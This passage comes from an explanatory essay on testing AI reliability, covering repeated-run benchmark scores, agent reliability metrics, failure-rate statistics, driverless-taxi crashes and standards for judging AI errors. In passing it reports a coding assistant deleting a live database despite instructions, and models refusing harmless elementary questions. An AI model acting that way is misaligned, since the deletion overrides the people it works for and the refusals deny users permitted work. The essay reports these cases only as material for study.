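| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |

A score for one question is therefore crude, and only the average over many questions is informative. The tester scores a task family by multiplying the pass^4 scores of its variants. If three variants are perfect and the fourth has five correct runs out of six, the family scores one third, so one wrong answer in 24 runs lowers the score by two thirds.

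### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind and Google, built Humanity's First Exam (November 2026) around these measures. They collected model errors that people had shared on social media and derived 23 elementary skills from them, such as counting objects or keeping track of things as they move. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, which had to meet three conditions:

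- Simplicity: the task and the failure are easy to explain.
- Relatability: people can solve it with common sense or by looking, without expertise.
- Shock value: a failure looks absurd in a model that can do far harder things.

Each seed also had to make at least one of five leading models fail at least once in four runs. The team wrote four variants of each seed, changing names, order or layout but keeping the logic and difficulty. Each variant also had to make at least one model fail. This gave 315 complete families.

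Four people then attempted each seed. The team dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the seed, and another 115 because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers in the key or similar faults. Finally, they removed one variant from each remaining family. The finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, and 58% of the prompts include an image. Eighteen models attempted every prompt six times without tools.

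| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single runs and 29.4 points behind on families. Much of the increase comes from the scoring rule, since a family gets full credit only if 16 runs in a row are correct.

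Every model had at least a 98.5% chance of getting one or more of those 16 runs right. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks but use it inconsistently. This overstates the ability of the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its pass@4 and pass^4 are almost equal, so when it got a prompt wrong, it usually got it wrong every time. If its errors had fallen at random across all runs, its family score would have been about 70%. One success in 16 runs on four different prompts is also weak evidence that a model can do all four. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

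### Failures on one variant in four

Failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. Gemini 4 Carbon had a pass^4 of 93.8% on single prompts. If its failures on the four prompts of a family had been unrelated, its family score would have been 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. Its actual family score was 80.5%. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one failing prompt. Testing one randomly chosen prompt from a family with a single failing prompt would miss the failure three times out of four.

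Different models often failed the same prompt. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three prompts produced only 11 wrong answers in 324 runs. Kelly and colleagues had checked the family for clear answers and consistent logic, but their human raters attempted only the seeds, so nobody knows whether people would fail that variant too. A wrong answer key or a hidden ambiguity would produce the same pattern, so a tester who finds such a prompt should try it on people before calling it a blind spot. But faulty keys can't explain many of the failures. When Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the wrong answers, it judged only about 3% possibly correct.

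About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction (31%) or miscounting (23%). In another 8%, the model answered the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. A language model assigned these causes, so the percentages are approximate, though a second model agreed on 84% of cases.

Extra reasoning helped much more with text than with images. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Claude Sonnet 5.5's overall family score rose from 35.3% to 67.6%, while Gemini 4 Neon's did not improve. A pharmacy should therefore test its software at the effort setting it plans to use.

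Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, because there is no reason to refuse a harmless elementary question. Counting them as correct would have raised Claude Opus 5.5's family score from 63.0% to about 67%. A pharmacy should record refusals separately, because when the software refuses to decide, a pharmacist spends a few minutes making the decision instead, whereas a wrong approval may reach the patient.

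### Whether people would score higher

The raters answered 90.8% of the final seeds correctly, although the exam's name suggests that any adult would get full marks. They worked at their own pace with pen and paper or a plain notepad, without a calculator or the internet, and typically needed about a minute per question. On single runs, 12 of the 18 models scored higher than the raters.

A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers on the original 315 seeds to the person rather than the question. For example, one question asked about an event that never happened, and three of the four people named a real treaty in response. People sometimes answer a question that has no answer, much as GPT-5.4 did with the missing X-ray.

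The 90.8% figure is probably a little too high, because Kelly and colleagues used the same four answers to choose the seeds and to score the people. A seed needed at least three right answers to stay in, so no final seed could have a human score below 75%.

Nobody scored people on repeated runs, so there is no human family score to compare with the models' scores. We can still put an upper limit on it, because a person can't get all 16 answers right more often than they get any one of them right. If the variants are as hard for people as the seeds, the average human family score is at most 90.8%, slightly below GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. If people's errors were also independent across answers, their score would be about 21%.

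These comparisons don't show that the best models match a careful professional. The raters had no tools, and a calculator would have prevented some of their slips. The choice of questions also biases the scores against the models, because every seed and variant had already made some model fail. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often models fail at ordinary easy tasks, even though 16 of the 18 models came out after the team finished writing questions.

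The exam gives better evidence of which tasks are hard for people and which are hard for models. Tasks that were harder for people tended to be easier for models (the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models had some of their lowest accuracy on counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. The human figures cover all 315 seeds and the model figures cover only the 136 that remained, but the accuracy of the five models from the writing stage put the broad groups of tasks in the same order on all 315.

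All four raters solved 86 of the final seeds, and at least one model failed at least once on 60 of those 86. These 60 seeds are good places to look for errors that no competent person would make, but the exam can't confirm that any of the failures are such errors, because four correct answers out of four are compatible with a human error rate as high as 53%.

### Measuring more than right and wrong

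When an agent carries out a task that takes many steps, a tester can also record what it did at each one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four properties from the way engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and defines 12 measures for them. The table gives one measure for each property, with p as the agent's success rate on a task.

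| Property | What it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts end the same way | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with reworded instructions, new data formats or failing tools | Success rate with the change, divided by the rate without it (at most 1) |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its results | 1 minus the Brier score |
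| Safety | How often it breaks a rule, and how badly | 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity |

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on every task. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that require web browsing and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and they used 26 of its tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

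Over those 24 months accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. The models' stated confidence came closer to their real success rates, but on GAIA it became no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but rewording the instructions still lowered several agents' performance. This is odd, because a person finds a rephrased request much easier to handle than a broken database. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

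The slow progress is partly due to how the scores are calculated. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, lists agents with accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0% but overall reliability from only 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that fails a task every time gets the full consistency score for it. The agent with 16.7% accuracy therefore scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, more than an agent with 62.2% accuracy, which scores 0.69. If an agent that always failed a task learned to do it half the time, its consistency on that task would fall from 1 to 0. Separating reliability from ability helps an engineer see what to fix, but a customer should look at both.

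The choice of formula needs checking too. In the preprint, every task with mixed results got a consistency of zero, so four successes out of five counted the same as an even split. Four readers noticed the problem, and the final version gives four successes out of five a consistency of 0.36.

In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider whether separate reliability scores will matter once accuracy is high enough. They think an agent working alone where the stakes are high would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the scores stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track for that. They concede that agents would be fully reliable in about three years if the current trend continued in a straight line. They don't expect it to, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the one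 before.

### The rule of three

Showing that a system is 99.999% accurate takes far more runs than most testers make. Suppose its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row are all correct is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record still leaves plausible, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

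When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, the rule of thumb from drug safety that gave an upper limit of 1% for 300 error-free answers.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

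Running each of 26 tasks five times gives 130 runs. Even if an agent passed all 130, that would show only that it fails less than 2.3% of the time.

Some industries have safety targets too strict to confirm by testing. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that an aircraft meets this target would take three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, of continuous flight without a catastrophe, so engineers also have to analyse the design.

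The rule assumes independent runs, but repeated runs of the same question aren't independent. If a pharmacy runs each of 300 prescriptions 100 times, it has 30,000 runs but only 300 prescriptions. If the software either always or never fails a given prescription, the repeats add no information, and a clean record rules out only failure rates above 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam came close to this pattern. For such a model, a tester learns more from new cases than from extra runs. Variants of a question also help, but less than unrelated cases do, because their failures are correlated. The correlation within a family of variants was 0.09 to 0.20 for the 12 best models. Four variants therefore give about as much information as 2.5 to 3.1 unrelated questions, by the same formula that reduced nine correlated judges to about two.

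The cases must also resemble the work. A test full of traps measures how often the software fails on traps, so the tester has to multiply that rate by how often traps occur in real work. If the software approves a nonexistent drug in 7% of trap cases, and one prescription in 100,000 names such a drug, the software will make that error about once in 1.4 million prescriptions. A pharmacy could estimate how common such prescriptions are from its own records.

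### Estimating failures too rare to see

When a failure is too rare to observe directly, a tester can break it into steps that are common enough to measure. Suppose one scan in 200 is illegible, the software guesses a dose for one illegible scan in 50, and the pharmacist who checks its work misses one guess in 20. A patient then gets a guessed dose once in 200,000 prescriptions. Confirming that figure directly would take hundreds of thousands of prescriptions, but a few thousand trials would give a rough estimate of each step's rate. Nuclear engineers take a similar approach when they model thousands of ways a reactor can fail.

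The estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities it combines. The tester has to measure how often pharmacists miss the software's actual guesses, because these may look more plausible than other errors and be missed more often. The calculation also leaves out any sequence of events that nobody thought of, which is a serious gap when the aim is to find errors outside human experience.

A second method extrapolates from the worst cases. Some failures have a small chance of happening on most inputs and a large chance on a few. If the developer can supply the probability that the software assigns to each decision, a tester can measure tiny chances of failure without waiting for a failure. Suppose the worst prescription in a typical batch of 100 has a 0.01% chance of a dangerous approval, the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance, and the worst in 10,000 has a 1% chance. If the trend continues,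 the worst in 100,000 will have a 10% chance, and the software will nearly always get the worst in a million wrong. A pharmacy chain that fills a million prescriptions should therefore expect a dangerous approval, even though none of the 10,000 prescriptions in the test had more than a 1% chance of one.

Testers can fit such trends with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate floods larger than any on record. They should check the fit by predicting the worst of 10,000 cases from the first 1,000. Outside testers may be unable to use the method, because companies that sell access to leading models often don't reveal these probabilities, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. Testers also can't use a trend in ordinary prescriptions to predict what the software will do when given a shopping list instead.

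### Severity weights and automatic failures

Not every failure deserves the same weight. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model grade each broken rule and gave it a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If an agent breaks a rule in a share v of its tasks, and the average weight in those tasks is w, its safety score is

S = 1 − v × w.

One agent on the Princeton tracker broke a rule in 6% of tasks, or one in 17. Its violations had an average weight of 0.53, so its score is 0.97, which sounds nearly perfect despite how often it broke a rule.

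The weights also let frequent small errors count the same as rare large ones. An agent that makes a low-severity error in 4% of tasks and one that makes a high-severity error in 1% of tasks both score 0.99. The first agent might put files in the wrong folder, while the second might delete a live database despite instructions not to, as Replit's coding assistant did in 2025. Few companies would consider these equally bad. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall average and recommend treating it as a separate hard limit.

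The driving test is a familiar example of such a limit. In Britain, a learner can pass with up to 15 minor faults, but a single serious or dangerous fault means failure, however good the rest of the drive was. California's examiners also fail anyone who makes a "critical driving error", such as running a red light or forcing the examiner to intervene.

A pharmacy could score its software the same way. It might automatically fail software that approves a potentially fatal dose, or a drug when the patient's record lists a severe allergy to it. It should choose these automatic failures by the harm they could do, not by how strange they look. Approving a blank page is a very odd error, but if there is nothing on the page to dispense, someone may only have to make a phone call. Approving a tenfold overdose is a mistake people have made too, but it can kill.

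In a driving test, one fault in 40 minutes is enough to fail because the examiner sees so little of the candidate's driving. With software, the pharmacy can choose how many runs to make, and the rule becomes stricter with more runs. The table shows the chance that software completes the test without an automatic failure.

| Relevant test cases | Software that fails 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
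|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| 3,000 | Almost 0% | 5% | 74% |
| 30,000 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 5% |

With 300 cases, software that would give one patient in 1,000 a fatal dose passes three times out of four. With 30,000 cases, software has to be much better than the target to pass nine times out of ten: it could fail no more than about once in 285,000 cases. The pharmacy should set the number of cases before the test begins and state it next to the result. Otherwise, a supplier could rerun a short test until the software passed.

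Automatic failures also make errors in the answer key more serious. If the key is wrong on one of these items, every system that gives the right answer fails, whereas on an ordinary question it would lose only one mark. A pharmacist should review each automatic failure before it counts, as well as a sample of the passes, because a language model grading the responses can miss a dangerous answer.

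### Reporting a human baseline

Calling an error non-human requires a human score for comparison, and many published scores rest on too little data. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions, gives a human baseline of 83.7% from nine participants. Its website once stated that people outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but its team has since crossed that out. The claim was weakly supported even at the time. If the participants' scores typically differed from their average by ten points, the baseline would be uncertain by about three points either way, which is more than the 1.8-point gap.

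A useful report of a human baseline states:

- who the people were, how many took part, and how the testers recruited and paid them
- the time limit, the tools allowed and the date, including whether anyone could use AI
- whether they answered the same prompts as the system, with every variant
- how many answers each task family received, and the highest error rate those answers leave plausible
- the spread of individual scores as well as the average
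- whether the testers used one set of answers to choose the questions and another to score people
- how many wrong answers came from a faulty question

Kelly and colleagues meet several of these standards. They excluded raters who had written or reviewed a question, banned the same tools for people and models, recorded solving times, and had a reviewer examine every wrong answer. But they say little about who the raters were. They also gave the raters only the seeds and did not collect a second set of answers after choosing the questions.

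Repeated runs are hard to reproduce with people, who remember a question they have just seen. When Studdiford and Lupyan asked the same question twice, participants tended to repeat their errors, so a second answer isn't independent of the first. A tester can instead give each person several variants of a question and count how many people get them all right.

Suppose 60 pharmacists each answer five variants, and three of them make one mistake each. Together they get 297 of 300 answers right, or 99%, but only 57 of the 60 pharmacists, or 95%, get all five right. If the software gets all five right in 96% of its attempts, it does slightly better than the pharmacists on the same measure. Comparing its 96% with their 99% would make it look worse. These figures don't settle whether matching people should be enough to pass.

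## Fewer errors or familiar errors: which standard AI should meet

A pharmacy that knows how often its software and its pharmacists make errors still has to decide which standard the software must meet. Under a total-harm standard, a system is fit for a job if it causes less harm than the people who would otherwise do it. A stricter reasonable-person standard also requires the system to avoid errors that a careful and competent person would not make. Software that halved the number of dangerous dispensing errors but occasionally approved a drug that doesn't exist would meet the total-harm standard but fail the reasonable-person one.

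Driverless taxis provide the best evidence on which standard AI should meet. They work without a person on board to correct them, regulators collect reports of their crashes, and they have repeatedly made mistakes that attentive drivers rarely make.

### How often driverless taxis crash

Most of the evidence concerns Waymo's self-driving cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compares about 50 million miles that these cars drove between 2021 and 2024 with nobody at the wheel against 222 billion miles that people drove in the same areas. Companies had to report even trivial bumps, but people don't report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read every company report and kept only the crashes they thought a reasonable person would have reported.

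Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% fewer (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). It also had 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The difference varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin, where Waymo had only two.

Waymo's advantage on injuries is partly because 31 of its 64 cars had nobody on board to hurt. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and it includes only three crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo is safer for them. No Waymo crash in the study killed anyone, but 50 million miles is too few for that to mean much. At the human rate, we would expect about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so a car as deadly as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of no fatal crashes.

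Waymo has since published its own figures for 270 million miles, up to the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The injury figure agrees closely with the independent one. Neither applies to other companies. They don't publish how far their driverless cars travel, so, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. Waymo's cars also keep to roads the company has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026).

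### Driving past stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off, and other drivers have to wait. In October 2025 the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove past one of these signs. NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

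Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December for a software update. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its arm was still out.

The problem continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. Three other cars then passed the bus in another lane. The Waymo car's software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, the assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus's extended arms, followed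 by a fifth car.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo replied it had received no school bus citation since March. The same article gives 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, though in January Education Week (2026) had already quoted an Atlanta schools spokesperson's count of nine.

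Whether this is a non-human error depends on which drivers it is compared with. Drivers in general pass stopped buses often enough for Austin to put cameras on its buses, and five other cars passed this one. Careful drivers do it far less often, and it would be very odd for one to stop, wonder whether the lights were flashing and then drive on. A person's wrong answer was also the immediate cause in January.

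Two other faults look stranger. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 of its driving systems because the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a fast road (NHTSA, 2026). In June it recalled 3,871 because a car could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed (NHTSA, 2026). The notices describe what could happen but not how often it did.

### The argument that only total harm matters

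People who favour a total-harm standard accept that such failures need fixing, but deny that they make a safer car unfit for the road. Their argument has four premises:

1. An injured person is no better off because a human driver might have made the same error.
2. Regulators can count crashes and injuries, whereas they can only guess what a careful driver would have done.
3. The driverless car has the lower count.
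4. Keeping a safer car off the road also injures people, because human drivers will cause crashes that it would have avoided.

Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* applies this reasoning to a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. Children sometimes run into the road, and human drivers often don't see them in time. If the car braked hard and a person would probably have hit her at a higher speed, the crash is evidence that the technology reduces harm. A reader of Philip Koopman's newsletter on driverless cars argued similarly about the school buses, saying that nearly everyone commits ten or more traffic violations a day and that driverless cars have to beat that baseline.

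Waymo's figures give a rough idea of the stakes of the fourth premise. The company estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 270 million miles than human drivers would have had, or about three fewer per million miles. At two million miles a week, suspending the fleet would cause about six extra injury crashes a week if people drove those miles instead.

The third premise is well supported for Waymo on the roads it uses. The second is weaker, because some harms are too rare to count in time. No child had been hurt in the school bus incidents when Koopman wrote about them, but most cars that pass a stopped bus don't hit anyone, so we would expect even a dangerous habit of passing buses to cause no injuries for a while.

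### Koopman's reasonable-driver test

Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, and the law professor William Widen argue that a good average safety record is necessary but not enough. Their paper on acceptable safety lists several criteria that a driverless car must meet together. It should do better than human drivers in comparable conditions, avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, and avoid driving negligently.

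The criterion about vulnerable groups is a response to the claim that an injury is equally bad whatever caused it. Suppose a fleet prevented 100 injuries among adult passengers and caused ten among children at bus stops. There would be 90 fewer injuries overall, but the children would face a new risk and get nothing in return.

In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen propose that courts treat the software as a "Computer Driver" when deciding negligence. The software would be negligent whenever it took less care than an attentive, unimpaired person would have taken in similar circumstances, and the manufacturer would be responsible. The law judges human drivers the same way. A driver who injures someone by running a red light can't escape liability by pointing to 20 years without an accident.

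Applied to Santa Monica, the test raises the question of how carefully the car was driving before it braked. Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* argues that a reasonable driver would take extra care in the chaos of a school drop-off. Fast braking is then not a full defence, because a careful driver might already have been going slowly enough to stop. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts this with Waymo's stricter benchmark, an imaginary driver who is always attentive and never tired. A careful driver would not only react quickly when a child appears, as an attentive driver does, but also expect children near a school.

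Koopman also argues, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, that other serious faults may appear as Waymo's fleet grows. If the school bus fault was always there, Waymo either missed it or failed to act on it. If it was new, millions of safe miles with older software had not predicted how the new software would behave. The strongest reason to care about strange errors that have not yet hurt anyone is that they suggest the tests have missed something.

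His comparison with human drivers is weaker. He estimates that Waymo's record around school buses is perhaps ten times worse than people's, but calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. He also says that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. But someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need 167 years to drive as far as the fleet did in a week, so a fair comparison would use violations per stopped bus encountered. The careful driver used for comparison is also partly hypothetical, and two experts may disagree about how slowly such a driver would have passed the school.

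Koopman concedes that judging driverless cars incident by incident isn't the best policy on purely utilitarian grounds, but he expects the public to demand it. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, finds both sides of the argument about driverless cars compelling.

In Austin, the two standards conflicted less than this debate suggests. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Pausing for a few hours a day in one city would have led to only a small fraction of those six injury crashes a week, so even someone who counts only total harm could have supported it.

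### Careful and competent drivers in British and UN rules

British law combines the two standards. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall than they would have been without those vehicles.

A draft of these principles appeared for consultation in June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier considered three possible standards:

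- as safe as a competent and careful driver
- as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average driver

The draft adopts the first of these. Average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a careful and competent driver is a higher standard. When an earlier government proposed this standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some critics think it is still too low. Several of them, cited in a summary of responses also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), argue that the public expects far more of automated vehicles than of human drivers, as it does of trains and aircraft.

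The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and rejected it. Britain has no large driverless fleet yet, so there would be too little data to show whether a vehicle met the target before it was authorised. Instead, officials would judge a vehicle's behaviour against ten principles, including that it should obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. A car that regularly ran red lights would fail the principle on obeying traffic laws, however few crashes it had.

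Officials still have to decide what counts as careful and competent driving. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining it as driving well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving sets a similar standard and would also require audited safety management and continuous monitoring (UN News, 2026). Automated driving should be at least as safe as that of "a competent and careful human driver", but only "as a general concept". A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. The regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

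Manufacturers will have considerable freedom in applying it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they may compare the system with a model of a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or do both, but they must explain their choice. One manufacturer could therefore argue that its cars crash less often than careful drivers do, which is still an argument about total harm but uses a better driver as the benchmark. Another could show that its cars behave correctly in each kind of situation, which is closer to Koopman's test.

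### When checks miss unfamiliar errors

A driverless car's crash record already reflects any safeguards. In most professional work, someone checks the result before it can do harm, so the error rate alone doesn't show how much harm a system causes. The fourth premise of human testing is that existing checks catch the errors that remain, and those checks were designed for human errors.

Suppose people err on 2% of cases and checks catch 95% of their errors. Then 0.1% of cases reach the patient or client with an error. Suppose also that an AI system errs on 1% of cases, but the same checks catch only 60% of its errors because reviewers don't know what to look for. Then 0.4% of cases reach the patient or client with an error, four times as many as with people, even though the AI errs half as often.

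In general, let h be the human error rate, c the share of human errors that checks catch, and m the AI's error rate. The AI breaks even when checks catch this share of its errors:

1 − h(1 − c) / m.

| AI error rate | Share of its errors that checks must catch to match people |
|---|---|
| 2% | 95% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 80% |
| 0.25% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0% |

If the checks still catch only 60% of the AI's errors, the AI has to make one-eighth as many errors as people to break even. The table assumes that human and AI errors do equal harm. If the AI's uncaught errors were twice as harmful on average, it would break even only with half as many of them.

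Someone who cares only about total harm should accept this calculation, because uncaught errors are the ones that hurt people. Familiar errors therefore have practical value even under the total-harm standard. The calculation shows that an employer should compare people and AI by the errors that remain after checking, not that a system must avoid every strange error.

The 60% figure is invented, and a strange error can be easy to catch. A database search exposes an invented court case in a minute, while an AI-written medical note that leaves out a patient's jaw pain looks like any other note. The catch rate depends on whether anyone looks for that kind of error. An employer can measure it by mixing errors the system has made into normal work. If reviewers catch 180 of 200, the catch rate is probably between 85% and 93%. That range is too wide to show whether a system that needs a 90% catch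 rate to break even has reached it.

Schneier and Sanders suggest two approaches. Developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes, for example by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily. Or employers could add checks that wouldn't work on people, such as asking a model the same question many times in different words, which a person would soon refuse to answer. The second approach seems safer, because errors that look more human may also look more plausible, so reviewers wouldn't necessarily catch more of them.

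### When different errors help

If people and AI make different errors, each may notice what the other misses. The best evidence that they can work well together is a Swedish randomised trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it. They missed about a quarter fewer cancers and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were also 12% less common, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

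This result strongly supports judging AI by total harm, because the trial compared whole ways of working and counted the cancers each one missed. It doesn't prove that the improvement came from the software making different kinds of error than a second radiologist would. Software that made the same kinds of error, but fewer, could have had a similar effect. The software is also a specialised image-reading system, so the result is only weak evidence about language models.

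*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared the problems that human and AI reviewers noticed in 72 data analysis projects by graduate students at the University of Michigan. About five other students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked their reviews and combined them into one. In April and May 2026, four versions of an AI reviewer built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the same reports and code. On average, each version raised only 32% to 36% of the problems in the human reviews.

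The AI reviewers were good at finding code that ran without an error message but calculated the wrong thing. In some projects, for example, students had tested their model on simulated data instead of real data, or loaded the data in reverse order. The human reviewers were better at noticing that a conclusion didn't follow from the evidence or that a chart was hard to read. Of 271 problems that all four AI versions missed, 58% concerned the argument or the interpretation of results. Giving the AI a detailed checklist changed which problems it found but did not clearly increase the overlap.

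A low overlap is not a benefit in itself. Lee and colleagues did not verify all of the AI's extra findings, so some may have been wrong. They also did not ask a second group of students to review the projects. They cite earlier research in which AI feedback on scientific papers overlapped with human reviews about as much as the human reviews overlapped with each other. A second group of students might therefore also have raised many new problems, though perhaps fewer about the code.

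Whether it helps that people and AI make different errors depends on how the work is arranged. When both examine a case separately, a disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong, even if neither knows how the other tends to fail. When a person only checks the AI's finished work, they have to spot the error themselves, often in a fluent report that gives no sign of what is missing. Separate examination also doesn't help when both make the same error, because they then agree.

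### Choosing a standard for a particular job

The total-harm standard works best where an employer can measure the harm. A large screening programme can count missed cancers, and a taxi company that has driven hundreds of millions of miles can count injuries. A hospital that wants to use AI for a rare disease may see ten patients a year and can't wait decades for the results. It has to judge the system mainly by its behaviour, as British officials plan to do with cars, so an error that no competent doctor would make is an important warning.

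It also matters whether other people rely on the system to behave as a competent person would. A child crosses in front of a school bus because traffic is supposed to wait. A doctor who reads a note with no mention of chest pain may assume the patient had none. In such cases, a strange error can cause harm that a careful person would have no reason to guard against.

| Job | Evidence about harm | What happens to errors | Standard that fits |
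|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting breast screening | A large randomised trial | A radiologist makes the decision | Total harm |
| Driving a taxi | Good for injuries, poor for rare events such as deaths at school buses | Almost nobody can correct them in time | Total harm, plus firm rules where people rely on the car to stop |
| Writing medical notes | Little | A busy doctor may skim the note | Reasonable person, until someone has measured the catch rate |
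| Finding court cases | Little, but errors are easy to check | A database search catches invented cases | Total harm after the search |

A software change can affect which row's reasoning applies to a job, because outcome data from the old version may not hold for the new one. Until the new version has its own record, its behaviour in tests is the main evidence.

How hard it is to remove the strange error also matters. In the pharmacy example, the software would approve a nonexistent drug about once in 1.4 million prescriptions. If it also prevented hundreds of ordinary dispensing errors over the same number of prescriptions, rejecting it for that one failure would leave patients worse off. But the pharmacy could keep those benefits and prevent the strange error by looking up every drug name in a database.

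## Which parts of licensing and hiring carry over to AI

The fifth premise behind human testing is that sanctions deter carelessness. They do this by changing what people choose, so they do less to prevent unintended slips and lapses, such as a pharmacist picking up the wrong vial.

An AI system has no career to lose, so the premise fails for the system itself. A developer could add a warning about punishment to the prompt, but that would be one more instruction, and a tester would have to measure whether it reduced errors. The company that sells the system does have revenue to lose. Suppose a fault would cost it £2 million to find and fix, and regulators would discover the fault one time in ten if the company did nothing. A company that cares only about money will do the work only if

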